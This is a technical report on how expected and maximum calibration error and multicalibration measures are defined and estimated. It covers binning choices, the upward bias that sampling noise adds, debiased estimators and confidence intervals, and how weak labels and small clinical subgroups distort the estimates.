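# Expected and maximum calibration error: what they measure and how weak labels distort their estimates

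## What ECE measures, and what its maximum is taken over

A classifier that outputs probabilities is *calibrated* when those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the event should happen in 80% of the cases to which the classifier gives an 80% chance. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common single-number measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. Related measures replace the average with a maximum, which gives the error for the worst range of scores or the worst-served group of people.

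Calibration matters most when someone acts on the probability itself. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of disease diagnosis. If doctors treat everyone who scores above a threshold, patients whose scores are too low may go untreated.

### Two classes and many

With two classes the definition is short. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $Z$ be the score, meaning the probability that the predictor gives to $Y=1$. The predictor is calibrated if

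$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=z] = z$$

for every score $z$ that it gives. Since $Y$ is 0 or 1, the left-hand side is just the share of positives among the cases with score $z$.

A classifier with many classes outputs a probability for each class, but the usual definition of calibration uses only the largest. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call the probability of the predicted class its confidence, and require that a share $p$ of the predictions with confidence $p$ be correct. This is the binary definition with "the prediction was right" as the event, so everything below also applies to classifiers with many classes. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, object that this definition ignores the other probabilities, and a physician may care about the second or third most likely disease.

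Both definitions apply to a two-class problem, but they can give different values. A score of 0.2 for "positive" is a confidence of 0.8 in "negative", so the top-class definition pools it with scores of 0.8. Suppose a predictor gives half the cases 0.2 and half 0.8, and the true rates are 0.15 and 0.75. By the binary definition, every score is off by 0.05. By the top-class definition, the predictor is underconfident about the negatives and overconfident about the positives by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the calibration error is zero. Differences are usually smaller in practice. calzone's *Expected Calibration Error (ECE) and Maximum Calibration Error (MCE)*, a documentation page for a Python package, reports an ECE of 0.0096 by the top-class definition and 0.0121 by the binary one for a simulated dataset. An ECE for a binary task is still hard to interpret without knowing which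 definition it follows. The rest of this report uses the binary definition unless otherwise noted.

### From a diagram to a number

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, so a calibrated predictor lies on the diagonal. Machine-learning papers usually trace the diagram to a 1983 paper by DeGroot and Fienberg, and its standard example is a forecast of rain. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, introduced ECE and maximum calibration error (MCE) to measure departures from that diagonal, and computed both over ten bins of the score. Most later work cites their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which repeats the definitions. Both papers deal with binary classifiers. Guo and colleagues then applied the measures to the top class of neural networks, and found that a 110-layer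 image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much too confident. Two years later Nixon and colleagues, who consider ECE a poor measure, already described it as the default in research and industry. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, lists the accumulated objections and notes that people still use it.

In the population, meaning with unlimited data, ECE is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z\,\bigr|.$$

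The inner expectation is the true frequency of the event at a given score, the absolute value is the size of the gap between that frequency and the score, and the outer expectation averages this gap over the scores the predictor gives. We cannot compute this average directly from a finite sample of continuous scores, because almost every score occurs only once and the observed frequency in a single case is either 0 or 1.

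Hence the bins. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and in each bin $b$ compare the average label $\bar y_b$ with the average prediction $\bar p_b$. If the bin holds $n_b$ of the $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr|.$$

Hansen and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, a common choice. Others put the same number of predictions in each bin. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of a screening model for tissue images, does this with fifteen bins, because class imbalance would leave some high-confidence bins empty if the widths were equal. The choice of bins affects the estimated ECE. Pavlovic's example of nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads has an ECE of 0.104 with five equal-width bins and 0.176 with ten. Wide bins can also hide errors because overconfident and underconfident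 predictions in the same bin offset each other, as Nixon and colleagues note. On a finite sample, even a perfectly calibrated predictor will generally have an estimated ECE above zero.

One line of algebra makes the rest of the subject easier. Write out the averages in a bin's term and the bin's own size cancels:

$$\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr| \;=\; \frac{n_b}{n}\,\Bigl|\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b}(y_i - p_i)\Bigr| \;=\; \Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in b}(y_i - p_i)\Bigr|.$$

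The quantity inside the last pair of bars is the bin's *residual moment*, which is the number of positives in the bin minus the sum of the bin's predicted scores, divided by the size of the whole sample. ECE is the sum of the absolute residual moments over all bins. It therefore depends on the labels only through the number of positives in each bin, so someone without individual labels can still estimate ECE if they can estimate those totals another way.

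### Worst bin, worst subgroup, worst cell

MCE is the largest gap in any single score bin, $\max_b |\bar y_b - \bar p_b|$, regardless of how many examples the bin holds. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk applications, where one badly wrong range of scores may be enough to cause harm. MCE is never smaller than ECE, because ECE is a weighted average of the same gaps.

The other two maxima involve groups. They come out of work on *multicalibration*, a requirement that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018: a predictor should be calibrated on every one of a collection of possibly overlapping subgroups at once, as well as overall. To measure how far a predictor falls short, cross the subgroups with the score bins. Each combination is a *cell*, and each cell has a residual moment $m_{g,b}$, which again has the whole sample size $n$ as its denominator. Futami and Ishida (2026),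 in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, build both group measures from this one table of moments. With $\mu_g$ for the share of the sample that belongs to group $g$,

$$\mathrm{maxECE} = \max_g \frac{1}{\mu_g}\sum_b |m_{g,b}|, \qquad \mathrm{MC} = \max_{g,b}\,|m_{g,b}|.$$

The first, maxECE, is the largest ordinary ECE among the subgroups, each computed separately. Dividing by $\mu_g$ puts small groups on the same scale as large ones. Hansen and colleagues measure multicalibration this way, over lists of 10 to 20 subgroups per dataset. They prefer a maximum to a mean because averaging over groups of different sizes and overlaps raises its own fairness problems.

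The second, multicalibration error (MC), is the largest absolute moment of any cell, not divided by the cell's share of the data. Because every moment is an average over the full sample, its sampling error depends on $n$ rather than on the number of examples in the cell. Futami and Ishida show that, with a finite list of groups and bins, the error of the estimate shrinks like $\sqrt{\log(\text{number of cells})/n}$, so even a long list of groups adds little error. MCE and maxECE divide by counts that can be small, so they become unstable when the maximum comes from few examples. But a cell with 1% of the data can never contribute more than 0.01 to MC, however wrong its scores are, so Futami and Ishida report maxECE alongside it.

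### One thousand predictions

A made-up example shows how much the four numbers can differ. A predictor gives each of 1,000 people a score of either 0.2 or 0.8. Of these people, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B.

| Cell | Examples | Positives implied by the score | Actual positives | Gap within the cell | Residual moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 110 | 0.02 | +0.010 |
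| A, score 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 312 | 0.02 | −0.008 |
| B, score 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 24 | 0.20 | +0.012 |
| B, score 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 0.30 | −0.012 |

ECE does not use the groups. The 560 low scores imply 112 positives, but 134 of these people are positive, so the moment is 22/1,000, or 0.022. The 440 high scores imply 352 positives, but only 332 are positive, so the moment is −20/1,000, or 0.020 in absolute value. ECE is the sum of the two absolute values, 0.042.

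MCE uses each bin's excess or shortfall divided by that bin's own size. The low bin is off by 22/560, about 0.039, and the high bin by 20/440, about 0.045. MCE is the larger of the two, 0.045.

To find maxECE, we compute the ECE of each group and take the largest. In group A, the two cells are off by 10 and 8 people out of 900, so its ECE is 0.02. In group B, they are off by 12 people each out of 100, so its ECE is 0.24. The maxECE is therefore **0.24**.

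MC is the largest entry in the last column of the table, **0.012**, and B's two cells tie for it.

The same predictions thus yield values that differ by a factor of twenty, all of them correct. By ECE or MCE, the predictor seems to be off by four or five percentage points, but for members of B it is off by 20 points at low scores and 30 points at high scores. The maximum in MC does fall on the right group, but its value looks negligible. Even if all 40 of B's high-scoring members had been negative, MC would have been only 0.032.

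MC also depends on whether the list of groups includes the whole population as a group. The formula above leaves it out. Including it raises MC from 0.012 to 0.022 for the same predictor, because the largest moment is then that of the pooled low bin.

### Other things that authors call a maximum

"Maximum calibration error" has more than one definition. *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a University of Washington course note, defines it as the largest gap after weighting by the probability of the score, but describes the weighting as a design choice and mentions the unweighted version as the alternative. On the thousand predictions, the weighted maximum is 0.022 and comes from the low bin, while the usual MCE is 0.045 and comes from the other bin. The weighted maximum is one term of the sum that makes up ECE, so it can never exceed ECE, whereas the usual MCE can never be below it. If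 a paper reports an MCE below its ECE on the same data and bins, it isn't using the usual definition.

Other papers use "MCE" for *multicalibration* error. In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), it is the largest absolute sum of residuals over any group and bin, with no division, so it would be 12 in the example. In *MCGrad* (2025), it is the maximum over protected groups of a normalised statistic, which is taken over the worst score interval of any length and so needs no fixed bins. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines an "expected multicalibration error" that, despite its name, is a maximum over groups. It resembles maxECE without the division by group share. In the example it is 0.024, the larger of 0.018 for A and 0.024 for B, which is a tenth of the maxECE because B is a tenth of the sample.

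Even within a single paper the line between sum and maximum can blur. Futami and Ishida define MC in general as the largest value of

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,w(Z)\,(Y - Z)\,]\,\bigr|,$$

where $X$ stands for everything known about a case, $c$ picks out a group and $w$ is a weight that depends on the score. Take one group, everybody, and let $w$ be any function with values between −1 and 1. The best choice is then +1 wherever the residual is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, all the terms add up, and the result is exactly ECE. If $w$ may only switch on one bin at a time, the result is the largest single term, which is the course note's weighted maximum. Futami and Ishida's main text describes this second case as binned ECE. The formula that they use in their experiments is the proper sum.

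### What a low ECE leaves open

A predictor can be well calibrated without using any information about the individual case. Of the thousand people in the example, 466 are positive. A predictor that gave all thousand people a score of 0.466 would have an ECE and an MCE of zero. Its maxECE would be 0.026, because the positive rate in B is 44%, and its MC would be about 0.003. It beats the two-score predictor on all four measures, but it is useless for telling people apart because it gives everyone the same score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the constant predictor classifies 534 people correctly and the two-score predictor 758. Pavlovic makes the same point with ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that always predicts "cat" with 70% confidence.

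For this reason, some researchers report the Brier score next to ECE. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, and it measures how well a predictor separates the cases as well as how well it is calibrated. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score correctly ranks the two-score predictor (0.185) ahead of the constant predictor (0.249).

A model can also separate the classes well but be poorly calibrated. In a simulation by Naeini and colleagues, a support vector machine classifier reached 99% accuracy on two classes, yet its ECE was 0.14 and its MCE 0.35. It ranked the cases almost perfectly but assigned them inaccurate probabilities. Such a model is easy to recalibrate because its scores already contain the information needed to tell the classes apart, whereas the constant predictor has to be replaced.

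A low overall ECE also doesn't guarantee a low ECE in each subgroup. If group A stays the same, but only 2 of B's 60 low-scoring members and all 40 of its high-scoring members are positive, B's errors run in the opposite direction to A's, and the total number of positives in each bin matches the scores. The overall ECE and MCE are then both zero, while B's own ECE is 0.18. Hansen and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that calibration differed by race in systems that select high-risk patients for extra care.

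### Recalibration, seeds and labels

*Recalibration* adjusts a trained predictor's scores without changing the predictor. The two simplest methods work on the logit, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns a probability into an unbounded number. Platt scaling replaces the score with $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma$ turns logits back into probabilities, and chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the labels of a held-out set as likely as possible. Temperature scaling has one parameter, a positive number $T$ that divides every logit, so a $T$ above 1 pulls all scores towards one half. This changes no predicted class, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly hard to beat on most of their datasets.

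The best temperature for the thousand predictions is about 1.21, which moves the scores from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.242 and 0.758. ECE falls from 0.042 to 0.003, but maxECE falls only from 0.24 to 0.20, even though fitting and measuring on the same data favors the method. Platt scaling, which has a second parameter, can bring ECE to exactly zero here, but maxECE is again 0.20. Both methods apply the same curve to everybody, while A and B need different curves.

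Results of this kind are usually averages over runs with different *seeds*. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run, such as the split of the data into training and validation sets and a network's initial weights. Futami and Ishida used ten seeds for their experiments on tabular data and five for those on images and text.

The calculations so far assumed that the labels were correct. A *clean label* is the true outcome, or a reference label that everyone agrees to treat as true. A *weak label* is any cheaper substitute, such as a list of known positives alongside unlabelled cases, the votes of error-prone annotators, or the output of a language model. If annotators missed about one positive in ten, the example's low bin would show 121 positives instead of 134, and its high bin 299 instead of 332. The ECE would then be 0.062 instead of 0.042 for the same predictor and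 the same people. But the low bin would look better calibrated than it is, with an excess of 9 positives instead of 22.

Futami and Ishida call a calibration error computed from clean labels an *oracle estimate* and one computed from weak labels a *weak estimate*. Their weak estimates always include a correction for how the weak labels arose, but from here on the term also covers uncorrected estimates, such as the 0.062 above. Comparing a weak estimate with the oracle estimate is the natural way to test a correction. The oracle estimate uses the right labels, but it still comes from a finite sample, so it can differ from the population value by as much as the effect under study.

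## A perfectly calibrated predictor that scores above zero

A simulated predictor has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label is drawn at random so that a case with score $z$ is positive with probability $z$. This predictor is perfectly calibrated by construction, so its true ECE is zero. But the usual estimate with ten equal-width bins averages about 0.031 on samples of 1,000 cases and about 0.010 on samples of 10,000. It would be a mistake to read the 0.031 as evidence that the predictor's scores are off by three percentage points.

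### Noise that cannot cancel

Suppose a bin holds 100 cases, all with scores close to 0.5. The scores imply 50 positives, but the actual number varies like the number of heads in 100 fair coin flips, which differs from 50 by about 4 on average. Over many samples, the signed gaps between the fraction of positives and the mean score average to zero. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before adding it to the others, and for this bin those absolute values average about 0.04.

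The residual moments give the total over all bins. A label with score $z$ has variance $z(1-z)$, and each of the $M$ bins holds about a share $1/M$ of the cases, so the moment $m_b$ of a bin with midpoint $z_b$ has mean zero and variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_b) \approx \frac{z_b(1-z_b)}{Mn}.$$

With more than a handful of cases per bin, $m_b$ is roughly normal. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up the bins gives

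$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}}\bigr] \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_b \sqrt{\frac{z_b(1-z_b)}{Mn}} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\int_0^1\!\sqrt{z(1-z)}\,dz \approx 0.313\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}.$$

The integral is the area of a half-disc of radius one half, which is $\pi/8$.

| Cases | 10 bins | 30 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
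| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The same approximation gives the estimate a standard deviation of about $0.25/\sqrt{n}$ across samples. For 1,000 cases that is 0.008, so zero lies four standard deviations below the average. The standard deviation hardly depends on the number of bins, so extra bins raise the average without making the estimate look less stable. Averaging over repeated samples reduces the spread but leaves the average too high.

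The constant 0.313 holds for uniform scores and is smaller if most scores lie near 0 or 1, where labels vary less. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) prove a bound on the average sampling error for any continuous distribution of scores in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. For equal-width bins, the bound is $\sqrt{2M\ln 2/n}$, or about $1.18\sqrt{M/n}$. It has the same form, with a constant nearly four times as large.

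### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Using fewer bins reduces noise, but a wide bin can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a predictor gives half the cases a score of 1/4 and the other half 3/4, while every label is decided by a fair coin flip. Each score is off by 1/4, so the true ECE is 1/4. With unlimited data in a single bin, the average score and the average label are both 1/2, so the binned error is zero. With 1,000 cases, the one-bin estimate would average 0.014 for this predictor, against 0.010 for the perfectly calibrated one. Using two bins, one for each score, is enough to reveal the full error of 0.25.

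More bins don't always solve this. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show that for any fixed set of bins and any predictor with a continuous range of scores, some data distribution makes the binned error zero and the true error at least 0.49. In their construction, the predictor is too high for half of each bin and too low for the other half. They also prove that binning can lower the population error but never raise it.

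Real calibration curves are rarely that extreme, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the effect matters in practice. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by Platt scaling and measured its calibration error on 25,000 held-out images. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They conclude that earlier papers had understated the calibration error of such models. But sampling noise also makes estimates grow with the number of bins, so an increase is evidence of hidden error only to the extent that it exceeds what noise alone would produce.

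### How many bins

Noise therefore raises a binned ECE computed on a finite sample, while cancellation lowers it. On average, the estimate is higher than the binned error, which itself underestimates the true error. As Futami and Fujisawa point out, the estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ECE.

To say more, they need an assumption about the *calibration curve*, the function that gives the true frequency of the event at each score. They assume that when the score changes by some amount, the true frequency changes by at most $L$ times as much. (A perfectly calibrated predictor has $L=1$.) Cancellation in equal-width bins then costs at most $(1+L)/M$, and the average total error is at most

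$$\frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term falls like $1/M$ and the second rises like $\sqrt{M/n}$. They balance when $M$ is of order $n^{1/3}$, which gives an error of order $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, get the same rate for the binning and sampling parts of their error.

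The cube root is 10 for 1,000 cases and about 22 for 10,000. It shows how the number of bins should grow, but the exact number is less certain. With $L=1$, the bound is smallest at about $2.3\,n^{1/3}$ bins, which is 23 for 1,000 cases and 49 for 10,000. Even with 23 bins, the bound for 1,000 cases is 0.27, too large to serve as an error bar. For the simulated predictor, a single bin is best because there is no miscalibration for more bins to reveal. The right number of bins depends on the shape of the miscalibration, which is what we're trying to measure.

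Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) show that computing binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a calibration curve to the test labels, with one free height per bin, and then measuring the curve's average distance from the diagonal on the same cases. In this "fit-on-the-test" view, the 0.031 is ordinary overfitting. One way to choose the number of bins is therefore cross-validation, which fits the heights on part of the test set and keeps the number of bins that best predicts the labels of the rest.

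### Simulations with a known answer

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) measured these biases for realistic classifiers. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network, so the researchers simulated data from models whose error they could calculate. They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four architectures and three datasets. For each classifier, they fitted a beta distribution to the top-class confidences and a smooth curve to accuracy as a function of confidence. They treated these two fits as the truth and drew 1,000 simulated datasets from them at each of several sample sizes. An estimator's bias is its average over the simulated datasets minus the known true error.

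Their main estimates used 15 bins and the root mean square of the gaps instead of the mean absolute gap, because squaring gives more weight to the worst predictions. For uniform scores and perfect calibration, the noise in this version is about $\sqrt{M/6n}$, or 0.022 for 15 bins and 5,000 cases. This agrees with their simulations, where the standard estimate could still be off by two percentage points at that sample size. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true error grew. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of the scores.

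Bins that hold equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width. The confidences of these networks crowd near 1, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. (For evenly spread scores the two schemes almost coincide, and the 0.031 stays.)

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed the *sweep* estimator, which chooses the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. They reasoned that a higher score should not mean a lower chance of the event, so a dip is probably noise. In the simulations of realistic models, the sweep estimator's average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of a debiased estimator of the kind described below. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models.

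In the study's most quoted result, Roelofs and colleagues used each estimator to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers, then checked the choices against the fitted truth. The sweep estimator led to the best method for seven classifiers and the standard estimate for only three. I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages. The two estimators differed in success on four classifiers, all in favor of the sweep, but if neither were really better, all four would still favor the same estimator one time in eight. The fitted curves were also all increasing, as the sweep estimator assumes.

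The estimator remains in use. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) relies on it for all its measurements of language-model calibration.

### Subtracting the noise

A more direct remedy is to estimate the noise and take it away. This works well for squared gaps. If a bin has true gap $g$ and $n_b$ cases, the observed squared gap averages $g^2$ plus the variance of the bin's mean label, and the labels themselves provide an estimate of that variance. Kumar and colleagues analyse the resulting *debiased* estimator, which comes from meteorology:

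$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b - \bar p_b)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b - 1}\right].$$

Suppose 54 of the 100 cases with score 0.5 turn out positive. The squared gap is 0.0016, and subtracting the correction of 0.0025 makes the bin's contribution -0.0009. Other samples give positive contributions, and for a calibrated predictor the contributions average to zero across samples. An estimate that can never be negative cannot average to zero unless it is zero in every sample.

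Debiasing helps most when there are many bins. To estimate the squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of cases proportional to $M$, while the debiased estimator needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{M}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the predictor outputs only $M$ distinct scores, none of them too rare. If the scores are continuous, the correction removes sampling noise, but errors can still cancel inside a bin.

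It also doesn't apply directly to ECE, which uses absolute gaps. Noise inflates the average absolute gap by 0.80 standard errors when the true gap is zero, but by less than 0.02 standard errors when the true gap is two standard errors, so the right amount to subtract depends on the unknown true gap. Kumar and colleagues offer a correction for ECE that worked well in their experiments, but they call it heuristic and leave guarantees as an open problem.

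Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting. For absolute gaps, this is because the expected value of anything computed from $n$ yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in the probability of "yes", and no polynomial has the sharp corner that the absolute gap has at zero.

They settle for an estimator that errs in a known direction. Binned ECE can be written as a sum of residuals $y_i - p_i$, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to whether its bin has too many positives or too few. Because the same labels determine both the signs and the residuals, the signs always agree with the noise. V-ECE chooses the signs on other data. It fits a recalibration curve $\hat g$ on four fifths of the test cases and computes, on the remaining fifth, the average of

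$$\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\hat g(p_i) - p_i\bigr)\,(y_i - p_i),$$

then rotates the parts and averages the results. If $\hat g$ lies on the correct side of the diagonal everywhere, the average is exactly the true ECE, and each mistake about the side lowers it. For the simulated predictor it is zero whatever $\hat g$ looks like. In their experiments Berta and colleagues replace negative results with zero, which brings back a little upward bias for well-calibrated models.

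They tested 17 estimators on imitations of 176 binary classifiers, with a median true ECE of 0.012. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated ECE in 69 to 98% of the draws, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13 to 34%. But plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE, and older estimators better ranked the eight models within each dataset. The true calibration curves in these imitations came from another fitted model, whose own errors may have made them rougher than real ones.

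### Testing one value

Since a calibrated predictor has a positive estimated ECE, we need to compare an observed estimate with the values a calibrated predictor with the same scores would produce. To simulate those values, we keep the scores fixed, draw new labels using the scores as probabilities, compute ECE, and repeat a few thousand times. For the simulated predictor with 1,000 cases and ten bins, about 5% of the results exceed 0.045, so an observed ECE of 0.04 would be no evidence of miscalibration.

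The threshold must be recomputed for each set of scores and bins. The earlier predictor that gave a thousand people 0.2 or 0.8 had an ECE of 0.042. Because it uses only two distinct scores, its ECE would average 0.014 if it were calibrated, and would reach 0.042 in fewer than 1% of samples. So 0.042 is good evidence that this predictor is miscalibrated, but it is no evidence of miscalibration for the predictor with evenly spread scores.

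Failing to find miscalibration in a small sample is weak evidence of good calibration. In simulated tests with a 5% false positive rate, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of two percentage points. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above ten points.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a long-used relative of these tests, compares observed and expected counts in each bin. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, start from the same counts and construct a confidence interval for the mean squared gap. The error of the debiased estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a miscalibrated model and faster for a calibrated one, so no single formula for the interval's width fits both cases. Their interval allows for either case and includes zero when the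 estimate is small enough. When it includes zero, the data can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one, but the interval may also include errors large enough to matter.

The common shortcut is the bootstrap, which resamples the test cases with replacement and uses the spread of the recomputed estimates as an interval. Sun and colleagues found that such intervals miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. This can happen with ordinary binned ECE because the bootstrap treats the gaps in the sample as real, noise included, and then adds fresh noise. Sun and colleagues' own interval requires a smooth calibration curve, a suitable number of bins that grows with the sample, and a sample large enough for the limiting formulas to apply.

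### What can be guaranteed in 2025 and 2026

Every method so far either assumes something about the calibration curve or measures only a binned version of the error. This is unavoidable because, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes for the root-mean-square version, no estimator can be guaranteed to converge on the true value without assumptions. Assuming that the curve is continuous isn't enough, because a continuous curve can still fluctuate too rapidly for any given sample to capture.

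Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, offer upper bounds on the ECE of a binary classifier that hold with a chosen probability at any sample size and for any distribution of scores. The labelled cases must be independent of the training data. Beyond that, there are two versions:

- One assumes a known limit on the total up-and-down movement of the calibration curve. If higher scores never mean a lower chance of the event, the limit is 1. No finite sample can verify this, but it is a reasonable thing to expect of a trained classifier.
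- The other assumes nothing about the original curve. It adds a small random perturbation to each score, which forces the curve of the perturbed classifier to be smooth. The guarantee then covers the perturbed classifier, so that is the one to deploy. Perturbations on the scale of 1/64 barely affected how well the classifiers separated the classes in three tasks.

Ciosek and colleagues recommend the perturbation because it gives tighter bounds, but certifying the error to within 0.01 or 0.02 still takes about ten million labelled cases. They also tested ordinary binned ECE on four synthetic calibration curves. It was very competitive on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added. Certification needs so many cases because it must also hold for curves like the fourth.

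A better estimator probably won't reduce this error by much. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies top-class calibration. Its $L$ limits the slope of the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal, whereas Futami and Fujisawa limit the slope of the curve itself, so a perfectly calibrated predictor has $L=0$ in Wang's setting. Wang finds that the worst-case error of any estimator shrinks no faster than $(L\varepsilon/n)^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. The bound also requires the confidences to concentrate near the classifier's accuracy. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, an error rate of 15% and $L=1$ give 0.022, and Wang advises treating smaller differences between models as ties. That seems too strict as a general rule, since the formula describes the least favorable curve and leaves out a constant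 factor.

Detecting miscalibration is easier than measuring it, and a test can justify many more bins than an estimate can. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, July 2026) calculates how many bins a test can use. It deals with forecasts of continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, and its "ECE" differs from the measure used for binary labels. This ECE is based on the probability that each forecast gave to values no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the ECE is the area between their actual density and a flat one.

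To detect a binned error of size $\epsilon$ while keeping the false-alarm rate and the worst-case miss rate to a total of $R$, the test can use at most about

$$M_{\max} = \frac{n^2\epsilon^4}{8\,\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)\bigr]^2}$$

bins, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Kipnis's example has 5,000 cases and a density that oscillates 50 times between 0 and 1, with $\epsilon$ about 0.127. For $R=0.1$ the formula allows 303 bins, whereas the cube root of 5,000 is 17. Seventeen bins would average the oscillation away. The formula assumes independent cases and a large sample with many bins, and it requires choosing in advance how small an error is worth detecting. That choice matters a great deal: halving $\epsilon$ cuts the number of bins from 303 to about 19.

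## The worst bin: maximum calibration error in clinical risk audits

The noise that raises ECE above zero has a much larger effect on maximum calibration error (MCE), the gap in the worst bin. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, computed both measures for 1,248 subgroups of simulated patients. Mean MCE was 0.341, about five times the mean ECE of 0.069. They conclude that the worst-calibrated range of scores is "badly wrong" even where ECE looks acceptable, and that an audit that reports only ECE will understate the worst miscalibration.

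### The KAISEN audit

KAISEN is a procedure for checking whether a clinical risk model works equally well for different groups of patients. Roy and colleagues tested it on simulated data so they would know the true source of every disparity. They created 16 prediction tasks, including sepsis, stroke and death in hospital, with 12,000 patients per task, and repeated the simulation with three seeds. Between 17% and 38% of patients have the predicted outcome, depending on the task.

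Each patient has 15 attributes, such as race, sex, income and insurance. The models' inputs exclude these attributes but include clinical columns that correlate with them. In one setting, the researchers inflated some of those columns for disadvantaged patients without changing their true risk, so some of the miscalibration in the benchmark is real.

The 15 attributes and three attribute pairs divide the patients into 78 subgroups per task, or 1,248 over the 16 tasks. (Roy and colleagues call each subgroup a cell, but here a cell is still the part of one subgroup that falls in one score bin.) The median subgroup has 308 held-out patients, 54 of the 78 have fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30. Within each subgroup, the audit divides the scores into ten bins of equal width and takes the largest gap among the non-empty bins. It requires no minimum count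 per bin, so a bin with one patient can determine the result.

### The noise of one gap, and of the largest

Suppose a bin holds $k$ cases, all with score $p$, and the predictor is calibrated. Each label has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $k$ independent labels has variance $p(1-p)/k$. The score is fixed, so the gap between the average label and the score has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

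For $p=0.5$ this is 0.029 with 300 cases, 0.091 with 30 and 0.29 with 3.

The smallest bins tend to have the most extreme gaps. If a bin holds a single case with a score of 0.55, the observed frequency is 1 or 0, so the gap is 0.45 or 0.55. MCE is then at least 0.45, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

Even a calibrated predictor can show a large gap in a bin of five cases that each have a score of 0.95. If all five are positive, the gap is 0.05. If one is negative, the observed frequency falls to 0.8 and the gap rises to 0.15. The chance of at least one negative is $1-0.95^5$, so a calibrated predictor shows a gap of 0.15 or more about 23% of the time.

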